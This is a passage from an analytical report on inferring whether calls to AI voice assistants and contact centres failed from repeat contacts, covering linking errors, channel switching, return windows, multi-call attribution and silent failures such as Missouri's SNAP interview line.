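Let *m* be the share of returns that the company manages to link. If it misses returns at random, it will observe a return after a failed call with probability *mf* and after a successful one with probability *ms*, where *f* and *s* are the true return rates. The likelihood ratio of a linked return is *mf* / *ms*, and *m* cancels out, so a linked return is as informative as before. The ratio for silence becomes:

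(1 − *mf*) / (1 − *ms*)

This moves towards 1 as *m* falls, because the silent group fills up with people who did come back.

False links make a return weaker evidence of how the earlier call went. Let *e* be the chance that the company links an unrelated call to the earlier one, whatever the earlier call's outcome. With no missed links, the observed return rates are *f* + (1 − *f*)*e* and *s* + (1 − *s*)*e*. Their ratio is closer to 1 than the ratio of *f* to *s*. False links multiply the chance of silence by 1 − *e* after both good and bad calls, so the ratio for silence stays the same.

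The table uses the rates from Rotterdam's line A, 0.49 and 0.08, as stand-ins for *f* and *s*, and again starts from even odds. The error rates are invented.

| Quality of linking | Multiplier for a return | Probability of failure after a return | Multiplier for silence | Probability of failure after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 6.1 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 80% of returns linked | 6.1 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
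| 50% of returns linked | 6.1 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 5% chance of a false link | 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 50% chance of a false link | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

When half the return calls are not linked to the earlier call, silence is nearly worthless as evidence that the problem was resolved. A company that treated every silence as a success and every return as a failure would get about 398 of 1,000 labels wrong, up from 295 with perfect linking. The last row could describe a busy office switchboard, where someone else from the same firm may well ring the bank that day. For phone numbers like that, the bank would do better to ignore repeat calls unless the caller also logs in.

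Using an average *m* discards useful information when the company knows which calls it can't match. If 20% of callers withhold their numbers, their silence isn't evidence of whether their calls failed, and the probability of failure for those calls should stay at 0.50. For callers whose numbers the company has, silence may count at almost full weight. The averaged 0.39 would be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

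If a company measures return rates on its own line with the same matching it uses for labels, those rates already reflect the missed links, and correcting for them again would count them twice. The correction matters when the company uses return rates from a source with better matching.

Loosening the similarity threshold in Webster's dashboard catches more true returns but creates more false links. Suppose a strict setting links 60% of true returns and gives each caller a 1% chance of a false link, while a loose setting links 95% with an 8% chance. Under the strict setting, a return multiplies the odds of failure by 5.2 and silence multiplies them by 0.74. Under the loose setting, the multipliers are 3.4 and 0.58. With the same crude labelling rule, the loose setting gets fewer labels wrong in total, 321 per 1,000 against 378, but it marks 75 successful calls as failures instead of 29. The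 better setting depends on whether the company is more concerned about rewarding bad calls or penalising good ones. The company would have to check a sample of call pairs by hand to find its own figures.

### Return rates when only half the callers are known

*RehearsalBench* estimated its 24-hour return rates, one pair for each type of call, from only the half of calls with an identified caller. Leaving out the unidentified calls is better than counting them as calls with no return, but it assumes that those callers return just as often. At a bank, they might include people who aren't customers yet or who gave up before entering an account number, and either group could return at a different rate. The method also misses a return when an identified caller's second call is unidentified. An observed return rate of 0.20 would be correct if the bank always recognised the same people, but the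 true rate would be 0.40 if every call had an independent 50% chance of being identified. The likelihood ratio of a return would be the same in both cases, because halving both rates in a pair doesn't change their ratio.

The benchmark also simulates a bank introducing an AI voice agent, but it doesn't measure how many repeat calls the agent causes. The records date from 1999 to 2003 and describe ordinary call handling, so the researchers had to assume the agent's effects. They assumed that it takes between 14% and 36% of calls away from staff, a range that draws on a customer survey by Gartner (2024), and they also chose how much it changes the probability of a repeat contact.

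Repeat contacts in the simulation rose by 0.10 percentage points. The AI models tested predicted a rise of 0.46 to 0.58 points, which *RehearsalBench* reports as a roughly five-fold overestimate. Nobody has checked the simulated effect against a real voice agent, so the models' forecasts could be closer to the real effect.

*RehearsalBench* recounts one real case, in which the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that a voice bot would replace 45 customer-service roles. The staff union then reported rising call volumes, and in August the bank reversed its decision. More calls could mean that the bot was failing people who then rang again, or that more customers had problems that month. To find out which, the bank would have to match later calls to earlier ones from the same customers.

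### Moving to another channel

Even perfect matching of phone calls misses a caller who hangs up and opens the bank's chat, writes an email or walks into a branch. Published figures on switching mostly describe the opposite journey, from digital channels to a person or the phone. *Voice AI in the Contact Centre*, which announces a white paper by the research firm ContactBabel, reports that US customers end up phoning after 21% of web self-service sessions, and that a live agent has to step in for 25% of emails and web chats and 37% of social media contacts. The white paper, *Voice AI*, draws on surveys of 1,000 consumers and more than 200 organisations in each of the US and the UK. ContactBabel's *The US Contact Center Decision Makers Guide* reports that 25% of callers had already tried and failed to solve their issue online.

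A customer's first call about a problem may still be their second attempt to solve it. If a quarter of callers have already tried and failed on the website, the assistant probably gets a harder mix of problems than you would expect from phone records. The company should also count those calls as failures of the website.

No published figure seems to exist for how often callers move from a phone assistant to a digital channel. A survey of 1,000 consumers in ContactBabel's *The UK Customer Experience Decision-Makers' Guide* (2025) gives a rough idea of where they might go. When asked how they would contact a company that had sent them the wrong item, 35% chose email, 24% phone, 13% web chat and 12% a visit in person. Only 12% of people aged 16 to 24 chose the phone, compared with 33% of those over 65. People who have just phoned a company presumably like the phone more than the average respondent.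 But if the age difference holds for second attempts, phone records would miss more of the young callers' returns, and an assistant that failed young and old callers equally often would seem to serve the young better.

Switching would do less damage if it were random, because it would only lower *m*. But a bad call may itself make people switch. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026, and only 27% said they would give a chatbot another chance after a bad experience. This is a stated intention about chatbots, and people who avoid the bot may still use the phone. Many would ring the same number and demand a human, and the bank could still link that call to the first one. But some would probably go elsewhere.

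Suppose half of the failed callers who return do so by phone, compared with 90% of the successful callers who return. With the line A rates, a repeat call now multiplies the odds of failure by 3.4 instead of 6.1, and silence multiplies them by 0.81. Starting from even odds, the probability of failure is 0.77 after a repeat call and 0.45 after silence. If the company ignores switching between channels, it will underestimate the probability of failure after silence, putting it at 0.36.

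The error could also run the other way. A customer whose call went well might track her request in the app, while one whose call failed might phone again because she wants to talk to someone. If 90% of the failed callers' returns came by phone and only half of the successful callers' did, a repeat call would multiply the odds that the first call had failed by 11. A company would have to link its channels for at least a sample of customers to learn which pattern applies.

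Switching channels is particularly misleading when a company compares two versions of an assistant. Suppose the old version fails 300 of 1,000 callers and the new one fails 400. With both versions, 49% of failed callers and 8% of the others contact the company again, and the others all do so by phone. Of the failed callers who return, 80% use the phone after the old version, but only 50% do after the new one because it annoys them more. The company will record about 174 repeat calls for the old version and 146 for the new one, and will wrongly conclude that the new version is better.

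Linking the channels would prevent this, but many companies can't do it well. In late 2025, ContactBabel also surveyed 211 organisations for its UK guide, and 46% called the lack of a single view of the customer across channels a major problem for customer experience, while 39% called it a minor one. It was a major problem for 53% of contact centres with fewer than 50 staff and 36% of those with more than 1,000.

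Some customers seek help again in places the company can't record. In an earlier release from its 2026 survey, Gartner (2026) reported that customers with a service issue were about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot, and that use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year. If the man at the bank asks one of these tools why his payment bounced, the bank has no second contact to match to his earlier call.

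### When the assistant sends the caller online

Sometimes the assistant deliberately sends the caller to another channel. For example, a bank customer calls to reset her password, the assistant texts her a link, and she hangs up to use it. If the bank counts any later contact on any channel as a repeat, her visit to the reset page makes a successful call count as a failure. If it checks only for later phone calls, it counts the call as a success even if the link didn't work and she gave up.

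*Which Channel to Ask My Question?* (2019) studies a hotline that suggests self-service or an app to callers. Its measures include the share of customers who accept each suggestion and the share who agree to leave the hotline for another channel. Acceptance is easy to record while the caller is still on the line, but it doesn't show whether she finished the task, and she may have agreed just to end the conversation.

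The bank can do better by putting a call identifier in the link it sends. If the woman completes the reset, the bank can record a success without waiting to see whether she calls again. If she opens the link and abandons the page, the call probably failed. If she never opens it, the evidence is weaker, because she may have remembered her password or may plan to reset it tonight. A later call about the same password would still count as a return.

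### Counting any contact or only the same problem

Companies also have to decide whether a later contact about a different issue counts as a repeat. Pearce's article gives the example of a customer who calls a bank about a mysterious card transaction and, two days later, about an investment account. Some centres would count the second call as a repeat and others wouldn't.

A company that counts any contact needs no topic labels or similarity scores, so it can't miss a return because the caller described the problem differently, and nobody can improve the figures by adjusting a threshold. Counting any contact also suits centres that try to review the customer's whole account during a call so that she won't need to ring again, because they regard a second call on another subject as a missed opportunity. Eyl prefers to count every call, whatever the reason, which fits this view.

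The argument for counting only contacts about the same problem is that unrelated contacts, like false links, make a return weaker evidence that the earlier call failed. The effect is largest for customers who contact the company often. If unrelated contacts count, a small-business owner who rings her bank three times a week will seem to have had a failed call nearly every time.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) reports a test by the company T-Tech that compared a new AI chat agent with an older scripted bot on questions about a referral programme, which pays customers for bringing in friends. The test tracked repeat contacts separately from the share of conversations that closed without a human, because a closed conversation may not have solved anything. Customers made contact again within 48 hours after 28.9% of conversations with the new agent,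 but experts found a mistake in only 9.3% of the agent's interactions that they reviewed. If the reviewed sample was typical, at least two thirds of the repeat contacts followed conversations in which the experts would have found no mistake. Some of those customers may still have had an unsolved problem, since a correct answer can leave someone waiting for a bonus, but it would be unwise to label all those conversations as failures.

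Counting only contacts about the same problem is therefore usually better for labelling individual calls, provided the matching is reasonably accurate. A company can still use the other contacts by measuring separate return rates for contacts about the same problem and about different ones, and giving each type its own likelihood ratio. The ratio for a different problem will probably be close to 1.

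Counting any later contact, related or not, can be good enough for comparing two assistants in a randomised trial. Stoianov and colleagues randomly assigned customers to two systems, and repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% with the old bot to 28.9% with the new agent. Unrelated questions should have been about equally common in both groups, so they would raise both rates without creating a difference. Randomisation doesn't remove the effect of channel switching, because one assistant may drive more customers to another channel than the other does.

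## Choosing how long to wait for a repeat contact

T-Tech counted repeat contacts for 48 hours after a chat, while the IRS waits 90 days after a call before it treats the matter as resolved. If a customer hangs up on a bank's assistant and calls again ten days later, the first call counts as a success under the 48-hour rule but a failure under the 90-day rule.

### Windows in use

The shortest common window is 24 hours, which *RehearsalBench* uses for its bank records. Call Centre Helper's *What is A Repeat Call?* describes two sites of one company that both use this window but get very different results. One site counts a repeat when a client calls at least twice within 24 hours. The other requires three calls, because it assumes the second call is about something the client forgot to ask. That may often be right, but the three-call rule discards the evidence from everyone who calls back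 only once. Checking what the second call was about would be a more direct way to identify forgotten questions. Atlassian's *Why first call resolution matters*, a guide from a software company, treats 24 to 48 hours as the minimum wait before counting an issue as resolved.

Seven days is a popular compromise. Dixon (2020), in *Ready to eliminate recontacts?*, used it to analyse calls from customers of Tethr, a speech-analytics company. He suggests that 30 days may suit companies that bill monthly, while banks and card issuers can often wait less than 72 hours. A contributor to Pearce's article calls seven days "a good base measure". Genesys' *Next contact avoidance*, a help page for the call-centre platform, describes a seven-day window that users can't change. None of these sources gives a reason for choosing seven, but a seven-day window contains each day of the week once, so a Friday call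 and a Monday call are followed by the same mix of working days and weekend.

Longer windows allow for problems that unfold more slowly. OpsDog uses 10 business days, which is two calendar weeks without holidays, and gives no reason. *First Call Resolution Rate Calculation*, from the caller-survey firm SQM Group, allows 1 to 30 days and suggests 5 for a status inquiry and 30 for an insurance claim that another department has to investigate.

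SQM Group's two figures reflect the main objection to a standard window. Some people call back after five minutes and others after 60 days, so applying one generic period to every problem is "dangerous", according to a passage quoted by Call Centre Helper. In *Repeat Contact Rate*, Mazanashvili (2026) proposes tying the window to an event, such as a parcel's delivery or, for a telecoms company, the billing cycle plus seven days. Mazanashvili also warns that windows of 14 days or more collect unrelated contacts. With monthly bills, the telecoms window would last more than five weeks, so it would have this problem unless the company checked what each contact was about.

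### The trade-off between late returns and unrelated contacts

A longer window catches more of the callers whose call failed and who return late, but it also catches more customers who contact the company about something else. A simple model shows how these two effects combine.

Let *r* be the probability that a caller eventually returns because the call failed, and let *F*(*w*) be the share of those returns that arrive within *w* days. Customers also contact the company about unrelated matters at an average rate of *b* per day, whether or not the earlier call succeeded. The chance of no unrelated contact in *w* days is then exp(−*bw*), where exp is the exponential function. A failed caller stays silent only if she makes neither kind of contact. Assuming that the two are independent, the return probabilities are:

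After a failed call: *f*(*w*) = 1 − (1 − *rF*(*w*)) exp(−*bw*)

After a successful call: *s*(*w*) = 1 − exp(−*bw*)

Suppose that 60% of failed callers eventually return because of the failure, after exponentially distributed delays with a mean of 1.5 days. Ding and colleagues also assume exponential delays in their queueing model. Suppose also that the average customer makes one unrelated contact every 60 days. The table uses a 50% prior probability of failure. Its last column shows how many labels per 1,000 would be wrong if the company treated every return as a failure and every silence as a success.

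| Window | Multiplier for a return | Probability of failure after a return | Multiplier for silence | Probability of failure after silence | Wrong labels per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 18 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 356 |
| 3 days | 11 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 253 |
| 7 days | 5.8 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 236 |
| 14 days | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 262 |
| 30 days | 1.9 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 318 |

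A repeat call within a day is strong evidence that the first call failed, because few satisfied callers would have an unrelated reason to call again so soon. But the lack of a repeat call after one day is only weak evidence that the problem was resolved, since half of the callers who will return after a failed call haven't yet done so.

After a week, silence is about as informative as it will ever be. Its multiplier is 1 − *rF*(*w*), because the unrelated contacts cancel out. By day 7 it has reached 0.41, and it can never fall below 1 − *r*, or 0.40, because 40% of failed callers never make a repeat contact prompted by the failure. Waiting until day 30 would add late returns from only about 3 of every 500 failed callers, but about 142 of every 500 successful callers make their first unrelated contact between days 7 and 30, and the crude rule would mark all of their calls as failures.

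The multiplier of 18 is probably too high for most real lines. In the model, fewer than 2% of successful callers return within a day, but on Rotterdam's line A, 8% of answered callers called again the same day. For some of them the first call had failed, but others may have been checking on progress, which the model leaves out. If 8% of successful callers returned within a day and the rate for failed callers stayed the same, the multiplier would be about 4.

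### Using the day of the return

A longer window weakens a return in the table because the company treats a call on day 1 and a call on day 29 alike. If it records when the caller first came back, it can weigh each day separately. The likelihood ratio of a first return exactly *t* days after the call is:

1 − *rF*(*t*) + *rF*′(*t*) / *b*

Here *F*′(*t*) is the rate at which failure-related returns arrive at time *t*. In the example, the ratio is 13 after one day, 3.7 after three days and 0.6 after seven. If a caller first returns on day 7, her original call is therefore more likely to have succeeded than it seemed before the wait. Most callers who were going to return because their call failed would have done so by then, so her new contact is probably about something else.

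The ratio passes 1 after about 5.6 days. If half of hang-ups were failures and both kinds of error were equally bad, a window of this length would also give the fewest wrong labels under the crude rule, about 233 per 1,000. If only 20% of hang-ups were failures, the best window would be shorter, at about three days, because a later return would no longer be strong enough evidence to make failure the more likely explanation.

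A company that uses the exact day of a repeat call loses no evidence by waiting longer, but it gets its labels later. Pearce's contributor recommends a similar approach for reporting, showing what percentage of repeat callers came back after one day, two days and so on up to seven.

### Problems that take longer to come back

The best window is longer when failed callers return more slowly. Suppose they take 10 days on average instead of 1.5, with everything else the same. A week of silence then multiplies the odds of failure by 0.70, which lowers the probability only from 0.50 to 0.41. After 30 days of silence, the multiplier is 0.43 and the probability is 0.30. Waiting longer than a week is now worthwhile, and the crude rule makes the fewest errors with a window of about 19 days.

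Some failures can't cause an early return because the customer can't notice them yet. If the assistant promises a refund in 10 days and never requests it, the caller has no reason to complain on day 3. Until day 10, *F* is zero and both multipliers are 1, so a seven-day window gives no evidence about whether the call worked. The bank could instead start the window on the day the refund is due. If callers who don't receive their refund then return after 1.5 days on average, counting contacts for a week from the due date gives the same multipliers as the seven-day row in the table.

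Customers may call back soon even after a call that did what they wanted. Dixon describes customers who called to make a payment and called again 24 hours later because the money hadn't left their account. The debit took 48 hours, and nobody had told them. The bank should record such a call separately from a call on day 4 about a payment that really is missing, because the first points to an incomplete explanation and the second to a failed transaction.

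### Estimating the window from observed return times

Emergency medicine has the same problem and far more published data. Hospitals often count patients who come back within 72 hours, but Rising, Victor and colleagues (2014), in *Patient returns to the emergency department*, found no known empirical basis for that limit. They followed 4.8 million emergency department discharges in Florida and Nebraska and looked for a return to any hospital in the same state. Patients returned within 3 days after 7.5% of discharges and within 30 days after 22.4%. Two exponential curves fitted the timing better than one, because many patients returned early and returns then continued at a lower rate. The slope changed most clearly at 9 days, which the researchers proposed as a better cut-off.

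Ramgopal, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Pediatric Return Visits to the Emergency Department*, applied the method to nearly 2 million discharges from 44 children's emergency departments and found the change in slope at 7 days. Hospitals admitted 23.8% of the children who returned by then, compared with 15.1% of those who returned later, so the two groups differed medically. But only 46.3% of the early returns had the same diagnosis group as the first visit, though some of the others may also have been related, since a diagnosis can change as an illness develops. The change in slope is therefore not enough to tell which returns concern the original problem.

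*Factors Associated with Return Visits by Elders* separates related from unrelated returns among older patients who came back within 72 hours. Of the returns for the earlier illness or treatment, 53.8% came on the first day, 29.5% on the second and 16.5% on the third. Returns for new conditions were spread roughly evenly over the three days. This matches the model, in which related returns fade and unrelated ones arrive at a steady rate. Each day had about 55% as many related returns as the day before, which fits an exponential delay with a mean of about 1.7 days. That is close to the 1.5 days in the example, but the data come from patients rather than callers and do not include returns after the third day.

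A company could draw the same curve for its own phone line by counting first returns on each day after a call. In the example, with 500 failed and 500 successful calls, it would see about 160 first returns on day 1, 49 on day 3, 13 on day 7 and 9 on day 14. The steep part comes mostly from failed calls and the nearly flat part from unrelated contacts. On a real line, people may also call back early to check progress after a successful call, so the company would need to check a sample of callers to find out how many early returns followed a failure. Nobody seems to have published such a curve for a phone assistant.

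*Learning Recommendations from User Actions in the Item-poor Insurance Domain* (2022) uses a more formal method to decide whether two visits by the same user to an insurer's website belong to the same task. It plots the gaps between visits on a logarithmic scale and fits two overlapping bell curves, one for visits within a task and one for visits that start a new task. A gap of 10 days was equally likely to belong to either curve, so the study used 10 days as the threshold. On a phone line, this method would separate related contacts from unrelated ones, but a related contact may still follow a successful call.

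Web researchers have also disagreed about whether a single threshold can work for everyone. They commonly end a browsing session after 30 minutes without activity. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (2014) compared many datasets and concluded that one hour suits most user-initiated actions. It also cites earlier work in which a threshold of 25.5 minutes did "no better than random" at identifying separate search tasks. A time limit that reliably finds breaks in activity can therefore still miss changes of subject, and labelling a hang-up requires detecting those changes.

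A company should estimate the curve separately for each type of problem when it has enough calls. If it pools password resets with insurance claims, the resets may dominate the early returns and make the window much too short for the claims. For rare problems, a rough window based on how long the underlying process takes is probably safer than a curve fitted to a few dozen returns.

### Weekends, bills and deadlines

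The model's steady rate of unrelated contacts is only an approximation, because opening hours and bills affect when people call. Aldor-Noiman, Feigin and Mandelbaum (2009), in *Workload forecasting for a call center*, studied an Israeli telecoms company whose line for private customers closed at about 4 p.m. on Fridays and stayed closed on Saturdays. On Sundays, calls picked up earlier in the day than on other weekdays, possibly because customers hadn't been able to get through the day before. On such a line, a customer whose call failed on Friday afternoon can't call back within 24 hours, so the lack of a repeat call in that time is no evidence that her problem was solved. Measuring the wait in hours when the line is open would avoid this. The problem is smaller for a voice assistant that answers at all hours, but callers who want a person may still wait until Sunday.

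The same company assigned each private customer to one of four billing cycles. Each cycle's bills arrived over two working days, and the company debited customers' accounts about a week later. In the company's experience, the private line was busier when bills arrived, and the finance line was busier on the day of the debit. If a customer calls about her address just before her bill arrives, a seven-day window will probably include any call she makes about the bill. Her *b* is higher that week, so a repeat call is weaker evidence that the first call failed. Since the company knows each customer's billing cycle, it can estimate separate rates for ordinary days and billing days.

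Deadlines can also bring people back long after a successful call. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of Missouri's food assistance call centres, notes that recipients must renew their eligibility every six months. A woman whose renewal went smoothly in January must contact the agency again in July, and counting that contact as a repeat would wrongly record the January success as a failure. The study also found that call volume depended on volume one to two days earlier and seven to nine days earlier, so a window that ends on day 7 might miss part of a second wave of calls.

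### Fewer unrelated contacts through topic matching

A company can avoid much of the difficulty with long windows by ignoring contacts about other matters, which lowers *b*. Dialpad, a phone software vendor, reports in its *Case study* that across more than 5,000 call centres, 32% of inbound calls in a 30-day period came from numbers that had called more than once. In Dialpad's own support centre, an experimental feature of its software matched only 4.5% of repeat calls to an issue from a previous call in the past 30 days. That figure comes from one centre, and the feature may have missed some matches, but it suggests that a 30-day window without topic matching would label many good calls as failures.

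Genesys does not check whether a repeat contact is about the same topic, and its measure counts contacts in every queue and medium. The company also markets software that routes customers to particular agents. Clients can optimise the routing for this measure, and the models retrain automatically on outcomes. A commercial system therefore already trains on whether customers make contact again within a set window, although it uses this to choose between human agents.

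If topic matching removed nine out of ten unrelated contacts in the worked example, then every 600 days the average customer would make one unrelated contact that still counted as a repeat. A return within 30 days would then multiply the odds of failure by 13 instead of 1.9. Again starting from even odds of failure, the table shows that the best window for the crude rule would also be longer.

| Average delay before failed callers return | Best window, counting any contact | Best window with topic matching |
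|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 2.4 days | 3.5 days |
| 1.5 days | 5.6 days | 9.0 days |
| 10 days | 19 days | 41 days |

Topic matching also misses some true returns, which lowers *r* in this model. If it caught only 80% of them, the smallest factor by which silence could multiply the odds would rise from 0.40 to 0.52.

The rate of unrelated contacts also varies between customers. In Dixon's sample, about 12% of calls were followed by another contact within a day and more than 20% within seven days, but only about a third of customers made another contact during the year. If customers made one unrelated contact every 60 days, nearly all of them would have made another contact in that time. Even if every repeat contact in the sample were unrelated, a steady rate of one per 900 days would be enough to produce the one-third share. At that rate, a 30-day window would do little harm for a typical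 customer. For the small-business owner who calls her bank three times a week, even a return within one day would multiply the odds of failure by only about 1.5. The bank can estimate *b* from each customer's own history and rely less on repeat calls from people who call often.

### Which call to charge when a customer calls three times

Suppose a woman calls her bank on Monday because her rent hasn't reached her landlord. The assistant wrongly tells her that the payment went through. She calls again on Wednesday, and the assistant has her resend the payment, which also fails. When she calls on Friday, a human agent finds and corrects a wrong digit in the landlord's account number, and she doesn't call again. All three calls fall within a seven-day window, so the bank has two repeat calls to attribute to earlier ones.

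| Rule for each repeat call | Charges to Monday | Charges to Wednesday | Charges to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the first contact | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge the last contact before it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge every earlier contact | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Counting the failure against the first contact suits a company that wants to know how many problems it solved at the first attempt. SQM Group's formula works this way, since it counts only calls with no earlier call about the same issue. It treats the woman's three calls as one unresolved problem and leaves out the Wednesday call. For training an assistant, that discards a useful example of bad advice. It would be worse to treat the lack of a recorded failure as proof that the Wednesday call succeeded.

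Genesys judges each contact by whether another follows within seven days, which amounts to counting a repeat contact against the one just before it. This gives the right label for all three of the woman's calls. When several problems overlap, the company should count the repeat against the last contact about the same problem. If the woman had called on Wednesday only to change her address, Friday's call about the rent would count against Monday's.

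Counting a repeat call against only the last contact before it is the better default for labels. Counting it against every earlier contact marks the same two calls, Monday's and Wednesday's, as failures but penalises Monday's twice. The double penalty could be justified by cost, since a correct answer on Monday would have saved the bank two calls, one more than a correct answer on Wednesday. But Friday's call also happened because of Wednesday's bad advice, so an assistant trained on this count would be penalised for Monday's call because of a mistake it made two days later.

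The choice of rule also changes the published resolution rate. For this customer, SQM Group's formula gives zero out of one, and Genesys' measure gives one out of three. If agents handled all three calls, OpsDog's measure gives zero out of three. It includes every call that agents handled but credits only those resolved on the first contact, so even the call that fixed the problem counts against the centre.

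The company also has to decide when each window starts. Suppose the woman had called on 1, 6 and 11 March. If the bank counts seven days from the first call only, the third call looks like a new problem, and the failure on 6 March goes unrecorded. Starting a new window after every call solves this. Reports that cover a fixed period can also miss repeat calls. Webster's dashboard counts repeat callers only within a chosen range of dates, so in a report for January, a customer who calls on 31 January and again on 1 February appears to have called once. Counting forward from each call avoids this, but the January figures then aren't complete until the window for 31 January closes in February.

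Dixon also numbers the calls in each sequence, marking one as a customer's third in seven days, for example. Keeping this number would let a company measure whether people return as readily after a second failure as after a first. If they return less readily after the second, silence after the Wednesday call is weaker evidence of success than silence after the Monday call, and a single value of *r* would not fit both.

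## Callers who never return

On a line with Rotterdam's return rates, most hang-ups are not followed by a repeat call, so most labels depend on what the lack of a repeat call means. A failed call with no observed repeat contact is a silent failure, and it looks the same as a success in a call log.

### Five reasons for silence

Suppose five customers hang up on a bank's assistant and none of them calls back. The first heard her balance and needed nothing else. The second was disputing a small fee and decided it wasn't worth the trouble. The third then opened an account with a competitor. The fourth found the answer on a web forum. The fifth wrongly thinks the assistant froze her card, and won't find out until someone else uses it.

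Only the call about the balance succeeded. The customer who used the forum no longer has a problem, but the assistant didn't solve it, so her call should still be labeled a failure if the label is meant to measure the assistant's performance.

The bank can find some of these failures in other records. It can see that a customer closed her account, and it can compare what the assistant announced with what happened to the card. But it has no record of someone deciding that a fee isn't worth another call. Some silent callers will also return after the window closes.

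### One equation with three unknowns

Let *u* be the share of hang-ups in which the call failed. As before, *f* is the probability of a return after a failed call and *s* the probability after a successful one. The share of all hang-ups that lead to a return is:

*R* = *uf* + (1 − *u*)*s*

The company observes *R* and wants to know *u*, *f* and *s*. Many combinations give the same *R*, as these three invented phone lines show.

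| Share of calls that failed (*u*) | Return after failure (*f*) | Return after success (*s*) | Observed return rate (*R*) | Silent failures per 1,000 hang-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 156 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 420 |

Data from more calls would make the 20% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which line the company has. Changes in the rate over time are just as ambiguous. If a new version of the assistant lowers the return rate from 20% to 15%, it may be solving more problems, or it may have convinced more people that calling again is pointless. The company needs two more facts that the return rate can't provide.

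### Missouri's food-assistance line

Callers who give up usually appear only in the phone log, but in Missouri's food-assistance programme many also appeared in the records as denied applicants. Applicants for SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor households in the US buy food, must complete an interview by phone or in person. According to the May 2024 *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, the state's computer system automatically denied any application without an interview after 30 days, even if the applicant had tried to get one. In July 2023, callers waited more than 50 minutes on average, and the phone system turned away 64,053 calls before they reached the interview queue. Missed interviews accounted for more than half of that month's denials.

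*Missouri sued after woman loses SNAP benefits due to long wait times* (ABC 17 News, 2022) reports that Mary Holmes, one of the plaintiffs, waited about an hour and a half on one call, then hung up because her prepaid phone minutes were running out. The state denied her application. If she had never called again, a rule that treats the absence of a repeat call as success would have counted that call as resolved.

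*Due Process on Hold* analyses daily reports from four of the state's call centres, which became available through the lawsuit. Callers abandoned an average of 54.5% of calls, weighted by volume. Three of the centres had rates of 57% or 58%, and the fourth had 2.5%. The court gives a figure of 32% for the interview queue alone. Some of the four centres also handled calls about other programmes, so the two figures don't cover the same calls.

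The researchers built a queueing model in which a caller who abandons the queue redials within hours, redials after several days, or never calls back. Callers who never call back leave without benefits, and the researchers count them as the model's procedural denials, which are denials for a missed step in the process rather than for ineligibility. Some callers who reach an agent also have to call again days later, for example after finding proof of income.

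The centres' data do not track redials, so much of this picture comes from inference or assumption.

| Quantity | Source |
|---|---|
| Calls received, answered and abandoned, waiting times, call lengths, staffing | Call-centre reports |
| Six months between renewals | Programme rules |
| About nine days before a slow redial | Statistical link between a day's calls and those 7 to 9 days earlier |
| About three hours before a quick redial | Assumption |
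| Share of answered calls that lead to enrolment | Assumption |
| Split of abandoning callers between the three paths | Range of values the researchers tried |
| New applicants per day | Fitted to waiting times |

Call volumes nine days apart move together, but that doesn't show that the same people were calling. The direct evidence of redialling comes from the plaintiffs. Holmes called three times in a week, for example, and another plaintiff called ten times in three days. People who go to court over a phone line are probably more persistent than most callers, so we can't infer much from their experience about how many others gave up.

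In the researchers' main illustration, 40% of callers who abandon the queue never call back, but this is one of the values they tried, not a measurement. They count seven equations and ten unknowns in their model, so it has the same difficulty as the anonymous call counts discussed earlier. Suppose a centre receives 1,000 calls a day and 600 are abandoned. If half of the abandoned calls lead to a redial, 300 people a day give up for good, but if 90% do, only 60 give up. The daily reports could be identical in both cases, because they don't separate new applicants from repeat callers.

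The researchers describe the number of callers who never return as a lower bound on procedural denials, since others may keep calling and still miss the 30-day deadline. But the bound is not strict, because someone who stops calling may still get an interview at a local office or when the state phones her.

If an applicant hung up, never completed an interview and was denied for that reason, the state can use the denial records to label her call a failure without waiting for her to call again. A bank could similarly check whether the payment a customer called about ever arrived.

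When a court treats repeat calls as proof of need, it can leave callers who give up after one attempt unprotected. In March 2025, 15,896 callers disconnected from the interview line after waiting 37 minutes on average, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Order* (2025). The judge wrote that the state had rejected 48.22% of applications solely for a missed interview, though the figure may be a share of denials, which is what the court had asked the state to report. He barred the state from denying applicants for this reason if they had made reasonable attempts to get an interview. An applicant qualifies if the system has turned her away more than once or if she has twice waited over 15 minutes in the queue, so a single call abandoned after 90 minutes is not enough. She can also qualify through an office visit or a scheduled appointment.

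The order also requires the state to phone every applicant at least once, which could reach people who have stopped trying. Missouri has contested the order in a federal appeals court (Courthouse News, *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*).

### Leaving because the answer worked

In web search, people often leave because they already have what they need. Someone who searches for an exchange rate, for example, can read it on the results page and close the browser. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called this "good abandonment" and estimated how common it was at Google, where they worked. Search companies had usually treated a query with no clicks as a sign of dissatisfaction.

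Researchers studying web search defined an abandoned query as one after which the user made no click and no further query for 24 hours, much like a hang-up with no repeat call within a day. From one week of logs in autumn 2008, they randomly sampled abandoned queries on phones and PCs, taking 400 from the US, 400 from Japan and 1,000 from China for each type of device. They judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each query without a click.

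They thought this at least possible for 32.3% of abandoned queries on phones in Japan, 49.8% in China and 54.8% in the US. On PCs, the shares were 19.0%, 23.3% and 31.8%. These are upper bounds, because Google's actual page may not have contained the answer. When the researchers looked at the real pages, the pages clearly or possibly answered an average of 70% of these queries on phones and 56% on PCs. That is roughly a third of all abandoned queries on phones and a seventh on PCs.

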